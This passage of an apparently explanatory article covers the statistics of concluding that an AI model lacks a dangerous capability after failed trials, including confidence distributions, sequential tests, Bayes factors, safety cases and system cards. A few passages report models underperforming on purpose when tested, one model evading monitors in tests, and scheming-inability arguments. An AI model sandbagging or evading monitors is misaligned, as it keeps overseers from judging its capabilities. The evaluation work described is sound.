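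Irregular also notes that an attack can usually succeed by several routes, each needing a different combination of skills. A model is dangerous if it can complete any one of them, so failing on one route doesn't show that it would fail on the others. Mythos Preview's early runs at Cooling Tower ended in the office network, but an attacker who already had access to the industrial controls could have skipped it.

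### Milestones and partial credit

Scoring each step of a task can capture information that a pass-or-fail score leaves out, such as Opus 4.6's partial progress on The Last Ones or the steps that Hong and colleagues counted in the Active Site trial.

Evaluators can also start the model at each milestone, with the earlier ones already completed, and multiply the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* discusses a 2024 study in which Phuong and colleagues used this method on a task with four milestones. Two of Google's early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. With a uniform prior for each milestone, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, at a 97.5% credible level. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a much higher upper limit, about 9%, by the same kind of calculation.

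The much lower limit depends on the prepared starting points. A model that does the task by itself may reach a milestone with useful notes or files that the evaluators didn't provide, or find a route that avoids the milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites work by Højmark and colleagues showing that milestone estimates can understate how often a model completes the full task. Milestones are good at showing where a model gets stuck, but evaluators need some complete runs to check the product.

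### How much of the ability the test brings out

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability, through better prompts, better tools or more time. If a test brings out an existing ability only a fifth of the time, the success rate in the test is a fifth of the true rate, so the upper bound on the true rate is five times the upper bound on the test rate.

With 100 independent failures, the bound rises from 3% to 15%, and the support for a true rate of at most 5% falls from 0.99 to 0.63. If the 100 runs also come from ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5, the support falls further, to about 0.17. With only ten failures, the bound would be 130%, so the test could not rule out any true rate.

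Such gaps occur. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62% with more. Much of the recent evidence concerns the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. AISI and Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, in which case the test with the smaller budget would have brought out only a sixth of the model's ability.

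The gain depends on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
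| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual small budget.

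The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models unlimited submissions, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so a hacking test that allows one answer without feedback is harder than a real attack.

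Evaluators can check whether the token budget was too small by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising at the cut-off, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Their scores of 0 out of 10 therefore put an upper limit on their success rates only at that budget. An attacker who used more tokens might do better.

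A flat curve is more reassuring, though the model's tools may just be too poor for it to use extra tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped progressing on The Last Ones well before the limit, which McFadyen and colleagues think probably reflects a real lack of ability. Checking is often affordable. Attempts at AISI's hacking tasks with a 50-million-token budget cost about $10 each on average, so the 100 runs in the opening example would cost around $1,000.

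Models may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested.

### Which problems more trials can fix

More trials can fix a shortage of evidence, provided they add new tasks instead of repeating old ones. They can also compensate for elicitation that fails at random. If each attempt elicits the ability a fifth of the time, 500 independent failures give the same 3% upper bound as 100 would with perfect elicitation. Evaluators still need to estimate that fraction from other experiments, because they can't infer it from a run of failures.

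More trials can't fix a fault that affects every attempt. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped each run at 10 million would have recorded only failures for Mythos Preview, and every extra run would have raised the support for absence. The same is true if all the tasks are too hard, if none resembles the threat, or if the model underperforms throughout.

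Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that their set-up completely hides a dangerous ability. A dangerous model would then have at least a 20% chance of failing every run, however many runs they do. A support value that allowed for this could never exceed 0.8, although the right CD would keep rising towards 1.

To get past that limit, evaluators have to change the test. They can raise the budget until the score stops rising, try different tools, and add easier versions of the tasks to find where the model begins to succeed. They can also run a stronger model on the same tasks. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which showed that the simulated attack was possible with AISI's tools and budget, so a broken test doesn't explain the other two models' failures.

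## Other measures of absence, and how many trials each needs

Suppose the assumptions hold, the danger threshold p0 is 10%, and a model fails all ten attempts at a task. The right CD gives "the success rate is at most 10%" a support of 0.65. Evaluators can also describe these failures with a p-value for the reversed null, a likelihood ratio, a posterior probability or a Bayes factor. Most of these need another input, such as a second success rate or a prior, and that input can change the answer more than the data do.

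### Rejecting the reversed null

After n failures and no successes, the p-value of the reversed null is (1 − p0)^n, which is 0.35 here. To bring it down to a significance level α, evaluators need

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

attempts without a success. At the 5% level, that is 29 attempts for p0 = 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only ten attempts and a threshold of 10%, evaluators could never have rejected the reversed null, however harmless the model.

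Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, derives the same rule and stresses that a run of failures can support an upper limit on the success rate but never a rate of exactly zero. For example, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran the language model Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 25 of them. That limits the success rate on any one of those 25 problems to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. When they ran the unchanged model another 128 times, it solved seven of the 25 once each. After 1,408 attempts per problem, only ten remained unsolved.

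The rule also fails many harmless models, because a single success blocks the conclusion. Chang calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would record no successes in 299 attempts only 22% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planning more attempts and allowing one or two successes. The table gives the smallest plans that limit false clearances to 5% when p0 is 10%.

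| Attempts | Successes tolerated | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 56% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 77% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 41% | 4.9% |

Evaluators have to choose the plan in advance. If they restarted the count after every success and waited for 29 failures in a row, even a model with a true success rate of 10% would eventually pass, after about 200 attempts on average.

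### Stopping early and testing several abilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), treat a claim of absence as a test of this kind. They derive exact tests and power curves for k successes in n independent trials, along with a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Applying their methods to published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

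Their sequential procedure is based on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which compares p0 with a lower, harmless rate p1. After each attempt, evaluators update a running total, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives as

L = S × ln(p1/p0) + (n − S) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)),

where S is the number of successes so far. They stop and declare absence if L rises to an upper limit, or declare danger if it falls to a lower one.

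With p0 = 10% and p1 = 1%, each failure adds about 0.095 to the log-likelihood ratio and each success subtracts 2.3. If evaluators accept a 5% error rate in each direction, Wald's limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. The test then clears a model that fails its first 31 attempts. One success during those attempts raises the requirement to 57, and two successes in the first 19 attempts end the test with a finding of danger. A model with a true rate of 1% needs about 40 attempts on average. The fixed plan with 61 attempts has the same 98% chance of clearing that model, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer attempts on average.

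The saving comes from stopping a long fixed plan early, and it doesn't make a very short test sufficient. A model with a true rate of 10% fails 28 times in a row 5.2% of the time, so no procedure that limits false clearances to 5% can clear a model after 28 or fewer straight failures. Evaluators who want to be able to stop at any point can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Chang recommends confidence sequences when the stopping time depends on the data.

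Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt the Bonferroni and Simes corrections to evaluations of several capabilities at once. Suppose evaluators test ten capabilities with 29 attempts each and report on each separately. If the model is at the 10% threshold for all ten, they have a 38% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.005 for each capability, which raises the requirement from 29 failures to 51 for each.

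The Simes method is less strict. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 2 × 0.05/10 and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. Under a standard procedure built on it, evaluators can rule out all ten abilities if the model fails all 29 attempts at each one, provided that the tests are independent. If the model has one of the abilities, ruling out the other nine takes 36 attempts at each, all failures. No correction is needed when the only claim is that all ten abilities are absent, because evaluators then have to reject every reversed null.

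### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

The usual way to test for absence in an uplift trial is an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the most common version, two one-sided tests, in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers choose a lower and an upper bound for effects too small to matter, then test the hypothesis that the true effect is above the upper bound and the hypothesis that it is below the lower one. If they reject both at the 0.05 level, they can call the groups equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds gives the same decision.

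In the invented 40-person trial, with bounds of 20 percentage points either way, the p-value is 0.006 for the hypothesis that the model lowers success by 20 points or more and 0.36 for the hypothesis that it raises success by 20 points or more. Both would have to be below 0.05 to rule out effects that large, so the trial is inconclusive. In the 400-person version, with bounds of 25 points, both p-values are below 0.05, although the uplift is also clearly significant. Tomek and colleagues point out that these findings are compatible because an effect can be real and still too small to matter.

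Evaluators usually need only the upper bound, so their problem is closer to a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers check only that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin. For a single success rate with a threshold p0, the one-sided version is the test of the reversed null.

The Active Site trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. To do so, the whole interval for the risk ratio would have to lie below 2, and the 95% interval reached 2.62. The 90% interval, which a one-sided test at the 0.05 level uses, still reaches about 2.2 by the usual approximation.

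The number of participants depends heavily on the margin. If the model truly gives no help and the success rate is p in both groups, an 80% chance of excluding an uplift of Δ takes about

n = 12.4 × p(1 − p)/Δ²

people in each group. For p = 20%, that is 50 people for a margin of 20 points, about 200 for 10 points and about 790 for 5 points. Excluding a doubling when only 6% succeed without help takes about 400 people in each group. At the Active Site trial's cost per person, such a trial would cost about $10 million.

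*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes a common rule for choosing the margin in drug trials. Researchers set it no higher than half the lower end of the 95% interval for the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo. Evaluators could do something similar with a form of help they already consider dangerous, such as coaching by an expert. If the lower end of the interval for coaching were a 20-point increase in success, the margin for a model would be at most 10 points.

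Axelsson also argues that an effect researchers would call noteworthy in an ordinary trial can't count as negligible in an equivalence trial. By that standard, a developer who would report a 10-point uplift as a warning sign can't use 10 points as the margin for absence. Small differences can also add up when each new treatment is compared with the last one. If evaluators clear five successive models because each gives at most 5 points more uplift than its predecessor, the fifth could give 25 points more than the model they started from.

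Poor execution makes an equivalence trial more likely to succeed, unlike an ordinary drug trial, where it makes success less likely. This is because badly delivered treatments tend to look alike. In an uplift trial, the groups also tend to look alike when participants hardly use the model or when researchers count dropouts in both groups as failures. Axelsson discusses adding an analysis of the people who followed the protocol. Hong and colleagues made this kind of comparison among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions.

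Researchers often skip the equivalence test. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of the reports, the researchers claimed equivalence after a non-significant result in an ordinary test. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, reanalysed 15 null results from a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 of the 15 replications as successes because both the original result and the repeat were non-significant. They tested for equivalence instead, with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, and only four pairs showed it in both experiments. Reaching 11 would have required a margin of more than two standard deviations. Pawel and colleagues point out that,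 under the project's rule, anyone can "replicate" a null result by making the repeat small enough.

Liu and colleagues test for equivalence by using the larger of the two shares of the confidence distribution outside the bounds as the p-value. They also suggest a more powerful variant that subtracts the smaller share from the larger, but this variant is dangerous in noisy trials. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, an estimate of 0.2 and a standard error of 4, the two shares are 0.43 and 0.47. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.47, which is inconclusive. The variant gives 0.04, so evaluators would declare equivalence even though the estimate is far too imprecise to support it.

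### Likelihood ratios

A model with a success rate of zero always fails all ten trials, while a model with a rate of 10% does so 35% of the time. Ten failures therefore favour zero over 10% by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.35, or 2.9 to 1. *Making 'null effects' informative* puts a nearly identical ratio, 2.95 in favour of a null hypothesis, in the conventional category of "anecdotal" evidence. A ratio of 10 to 1 takes 22 straight failures, and 100 to 1 takes 44.

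Unlike a support value, the ratio has a neutral value, 1. It equals 1 when there is no data, and it stays there if the test cannot distinguish the two rates. Evaluators who start with odds on the two rates can multiply them by the ratio to get their updated odds. If they considered zero and 10% equally likely, ten failures would leave a 74% probability of zero. If an earlier model had already done the task and they thought a rate of 10% nine times as likely as zero, ten failures would leave only a 24% probability of zero.

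The likelihood ratio depends on which harmless success rate evaluators compare with the dangerous one. After a run of failures, a harmless rate of zero gives the largest possible ratio. If the dangerous rate is 10%, a harmless rate of 5% reduces the ratio after 10 failures from 2.9 to (0.95/0.90)^10, or 1.7. Reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 then takes 43 failures instead of 22.

### When a clean result outweighs one failure

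Kaur builds an account of safety tests on this kind of comparison. If the elevated harm rate is p and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of it, a clean result in n prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying those odds by τ or less takes about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) prompts. If r is one half, a tenfold shift towards safety takes 458 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. Even 100,000 independent prompts can't produce a twofold shift if the rate is below about 0.0014%. For such rare harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

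The same formula gives the rate at which a clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence. Kaur puts this rate at about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench with r = 1/2. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence. The table converts Kaur's figures from bits to ratios, comparing a rate with half that rate.

| Elevated harm rate | No harmful outputs in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
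|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the top two rows, even one harmful output is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a harm rate of 1% should have produced about five. A harmful output favours the higher rate, but less strongly than a clean result favours the lower rate, only when the threshold is between 0.13% and about 0.27%. For ten attempts, that range is about 7% to 14%. At a threshold of 10%, ten unsuccessful attempts favour the lower rate by 1.7 to 1, and one success in ten favours the higher rate by 1.2 to 1.

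Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep false clearances below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

Comparing two models is harder still. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit measures only the suites' size, uses assumed harm rates, and treats the prompts as independent. It also includes suites with other purposes, such as XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much.

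Kaur then extends the formula from benchmarks to any test, including expert red-teaming. Let q1 be the chance that the test produces a success if the model is dangerous, and q0 the chance if it isn't. A safe model can succeed if, for example, the graders accept a plausible but useless answer. Each independent null result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q0)/(1 − q1).

The strength of a null result therefore depends on the gap between q1 and q0. In Kaur's invented example, a single null result from a campaign with q1 = 90% and q0 = 10% shifts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 prompts from a benchmark for a harm rate of 0.1%. With q1 = 90% and q0 = 85%, even five null results shift them less than eightfold. If the two rates are equal, a null result doesn't shift the odds at all, however high the campaign's success rate against dangerous models. If an expert tries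 a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, they count together as one campaign rather than as a hundred trials.

To estimate q1, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. In AISI's test on The Last Ones, they can use Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. If q1 is 30% and q0 is zero, Opus 4.6's ten failures favour "unable" over "as able as Mythos Preview" by 35 to 1. But three successes in ten are also compatible with a q1 of about 9%, which would lower the ratio to 2.5 to 1. More runs of the positive control would therefore help evaluators interpret other models' failures.

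### Posterior probabilities and Bayes factors

After ten failures, the posterior probability that the success rate is at most 10% is 0.69 with a uniform prior and 0.86 with the Jeffreys prior (the middle CD). Reaching 0.95 takes 28 failures with the uniform prior and 18 with the Jeffreys prior. Readers usually want to know how probable it is that the success rate is this low, and the posterior gives that probability, but they have to accept the prior to use it.

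A Bayes factor, which averages over a range of rates, measures how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses, whatever the odds were before. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, prefers it to power and confidence intervals because it uses the data themselves to judge how sensitive a study was, and doesn't require a smallest effect of interest. It does require evaluators to specify what they would expect if the ability were present. For the hypothesis that the success rate is exactly zero, that choice makes an enormous difference:

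| Alternative hypothesis about the success rate | Bayes factor for zero after ten failures |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 1.1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10%, all equally likely | 1.6 |
| Exactly 10% | 2.9 |
| Jeffreys prior | 5.7 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 11 |
| Anywhere from 10% to 100%, all equally likely | 32 |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 10 is strong evidence. An evaluator could therefore report strong evidence of absence from ten failures by choosing an alternative that includes mostly high success rates. Ten failures are strong evidence against a success rate of 60%, which perhaps nobody suspected, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%, if that is the concern. Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers who know the subject fix the prior before collecting the data, as they would a margin.

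A Bayes factor can also look much more impressive than the posterior from the same analysis. With a uniform prior, ten failures give a Bayes factor of 20 for "at most 10%" against "more than 10%". The posterior probability of "at most 10%" is only 0.69, because its prior probability was 0.10. A reader given only the Bayes factor would not see how low that prior probability was.

The choice of method may matter less than the error rate it allows. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated a simulation study that had favoured Bayes factors over equivalence tests. They set every method to the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence, and the methods then missed true equivalence almost equally often. When there are no successes, the methods agree because each further failure strengthens the evidence for absence on all these measures. A rule based on any of them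 therefore needs 29 failures if it is to clear at most 5% of models with a true success rate of 10%. For the Bayes factor against a uniform alternative, this requires a cut-off of 30 rather than 10.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how severely a test has probed a claim. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (Mayo and Cox, 2006) sets out the underlying principle. As *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) restates it, a moderate p-value is evidence that an effect of a given size is absent only if the test would very probably have given a smaller p-value had the effect existed.

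If a model fails all ten trials, the severity of the claim "the success rate is below p0" is the chance that a model with a success rate of p0 would have succeeded at least once. Severity is 0.40 for a p0 of 5%, 0.65 for 10%, 0.89 for 20% and 0.97 for 30%. These are the same as the right-CD support values, which gives evaluators another reason to prefer the right CD to the ordinary p-value.

### The measures side by side

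The table applies each measure to ten failures in ten attempts, with a threshold of 10%.

| Measure | Value for 0 of 10 | Inputs required | Failures needed, with no successes | When data are few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value for "at most 10%" | 1 | p0 | None | Stays at 1 |
| Right-CD support, or severity | 0.65 | p0 | 29 for 0.95 | Falls towards 0 |
| P-value of the reversed null | 0.35 | p0 | 29 for 0.05 | Rises towards 1 |
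| 95% upper bound | 26% | Confidence level | 29 to get below 10% | Rises towards 100% |
| Sequential test, 10% against 1% | Undecided | Both rates, both error rates | 31 | Asks for more attempts |
| Likelihood ratio, 0 against 10% | 2.9 | Two rates | 22 for 10 to 1 | Falls towards 1 |
| Likelihood ratio, 5% against 10% | 1.7 | Two rates | 43 for 10 to 1 | Falls towards 1 |
| Posterior for "at most 10%", uniform prior | 0.69 | p0, prior | 28 for 0.95 | Returns to the prior's 0.10 |
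| Posterior for "at most 10%", Jeffreys prior | 0.86 | p0, prior | 18 for 0.95 | Returns to the prior's 0.20 |
| Bayes factor, 0 against a uniform alternative | 11 | Prior for the alternative | 9 for 10 to 1 | Falls towards 1, but passes 10 quickly |

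## Deciding on a null result and reporting it

After a model repeatedly fails a test, evaluators have to choose between clearing it, applying the safeguards a dangerous model would need, and testing further. The choice depends on both the evidence and how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

### How much support is enough

Under Melilli and Veronese's proposed rule, evaluators clear a model only if H, the support for "the success rate is at most p0", exceeds a1/(a0 + a1), where a1 is the loss from missing a danger and a0 is the loss from a false alarm. Above that threshold, clearing the model has a smaller average loss, a1 × (1 − H), than treating it as dangerous, a0 × H.

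If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, support for absence must reach 0.99. With p0 at 10% and no successes, the right CD, which leaves the observed count out of the tail, reaches that level after 44 attempts. The left CD, which matches the ordinary p-value, gives a support of 1 before the first attempt, so evaluators who used it would clear the model without testing it.

| Cost of a missed danger (false alarm = 1) | Support needed | Failures needed, right CD | Failures needed, middle CD | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% (right, middle) |
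|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 48%, 81% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 22 | 13 | 10%, 25% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 29 | 18 | 5%, 15% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 44 | 32 | 1%, 3% |

Evaluators rarely know the cost ratio, but a rough figure is enough. With p0 at 10%, weighting a missed danger ten times as heavily adds only about 22 failures to the requirement. Lowering p0 from 10% to 1% has a much larger effect. At a ratio of 99 to 1, it raises the requirement from 44 failures to 459. Evaluators should therefore put more effort into justifying the threshold than into refining the cost ratio.

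A threshold should also specify what action follows when it is crossed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber capability and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated network attack but triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

### Averaging losses over a confidence distribution

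The rule averages losses over the confidence distribution as if confidence were probability. Melilli and Veronese themselves warn against confusing a confidence distribution, which uses no prior, with a Bayesian posterior. If H is not the probability that the model is safe, then a1 × (1 − H) is not an expected loss in the ordinary sense.

For a one-sided claim and the right CD, the rule has another justification that avoids this problem. A support above 0.99 means that the data reject the reversed null at the 1% level, so evaluators clear a dangerous model at most 1% of the time. If clearing a dangerous model carries a loss of 99 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the average loss is at most 0.99 for a dangerous model and at most 1 for a harmless one. The average loss over repeated evaluations therefore never exceeds the loss from one false alarm, whatever the true success rate.

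Even with this guarantee, clearing may not be the best choice for a particular model. Suppose the success rate can only be zero or a dangerous 10%. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely beforehand would also need 44 failures before clearing became the better choice. One who gave the dangerous rate a 90% probability, perhaps because the previous model had come close, would need 65, and one who gave it a 10% probability would need only 23.

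Averaging is harder to defend when the loss depends on how high the success rate is. After ten failures, the average success rate is 9% under the right CD, 4.5% under the middle CD and zero under the left CD. An evaluator who multiplied that average by the harm from a successful attack could report zero expected harm by choosing the left CD.

The rule also assumes that the test would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one. Evaluators who suspect that their set-up hides such an ability may never honestly reach a bar of 0.99, however many times the model fails, so they would have to improve the test or add safeguards.

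### What developers write and what their numbers allow

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

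For the lower threshold, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes. It applied the safeguards anyway, saying it would assume the capability was present "without compelling evidence to the contrary". The reversed null places the burden of proof the same way. Anthropic also didn't treat a low score as proof of inability. On one virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributed the drop from earlier models to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rewarded.

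Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the higher threshold, but its human trials were too small to establish this. In one, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Zero successes in five rules out only success rates above about 45%. In another, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift. Even a small trial can detect a large enough effect, but one this size would be almost useless for showing that there was no uplift. If five of the seven chemists with the model had succeeded at a task and none of the other three had, the one-sided p-value would still be 0.08.

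In a third exercise, a null result pointed towards danger. Six teams, all with access to Mythos 5, designed defences against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places 20% of the time. With only three teams of each kind, the exercise could also miss a modest advantage for specialists. Since no team worked without the model, the exercise doesn't show how large the advantage was to begin with.

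Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on qualitative findings, such as the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It described the remaining risk as low but higher than for any earlier model, "with significant uncertainty", and restricted advanced biology in the public version, Fable 5. That wording fits the evidence, and the restrictions make sense if a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, and MCNAIR, in an independent review, highlighted how much the assessment depended on labour-intensive human evaluations.

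OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both a weak and a careful reading of null results. In tests of how the model handles harmful requests with images, OpenAI dismissed a decline in the hate category as "not statistically significant". These tests measure safe behaviour, not dangerous ability, but the same logic applies. If an old model gave six unsafe answers to 300 prompts and a new one gave 12, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.15, even though the observed rate had doubled. Readers need the size of the decline and its confidence interval, which OpenAI provided for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

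Six days after publication, OpenAI added a clarification to its section on alignment, which covers tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions and safety limits: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also tested Astra against repeated attacks, and counted a defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. This measure is more informative than an average refusal rate because an attacker can keep trying.

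### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, contains a template for such an argument about the risk of cyberattacks. The template is for an inability argument, which has to hold even if the model has no safeguards.

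Developers start by listing risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a model might help someone without cybersecurity training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They then choose proxy tasks, such as exercises that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden string. They set a score threshold by measuring how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks. Finally, they test the model and argue that it can't raise an untrained user to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

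The argument also needs evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the threshold separates the skill levels, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues call the ways the argument could fail "defeaters". For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model is bad at, or a hostile state might have better data for training the model to attack.

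A support value covers only the test result. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability. If an argument depends on five claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. To guarantee 99% overall, each claim would need a probability of 99.8%. Goemans and colleagues didn't set a numerical limit on total risk because they thought linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field can offer.

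AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary of the paper, says that confidence in the argument should decrease as test results approach the danger threshold. Part of that decrease is statistical. With 100 independent attempts and p0 at 10%, the right-CD support is 0.99 after three successes, 0.94 after five and 0.68 after eight. All three results are below the threshold, but only the first would meet the 0.99 bar. AISI's main concern was that, near the threshold, a small error in the tasks, the threshold or the elicitation could reverse the conclusion. The support value doesn't account for such errors. AISI expects developers of more capable models to need further arguments, for example about safeguards.

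One part of the template is out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in a test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms by its own choice, but developers can no longer dismiss that possibility by assuming that models are unable to do it.

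In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use.

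The reviewers considered calculating likelihood ratios but published none, because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They also criticised DeepMind for not defining "severe harm" or estimating the remaining risk. Their standard was strict, since they assessed the case as support for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it that way. Even so, a model that fails these tasks may still have the ability, and more runs of the same tasks wouldn't rule that out.

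According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. This is a fair warning about abilities in every possible setting, but evaluators can still rule out a stated success rate on a stated kind of task if they report enough for others to check the claim.

### What reporting standards require

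The most detailed standard for chemical and biological benchmarks is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to state what results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also asks them to report the number of test items and runs, a measure of uncertainty, the elicitation methods and any safeguards active during the test. Developers should explain what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can examine them and vouch for them in the report.

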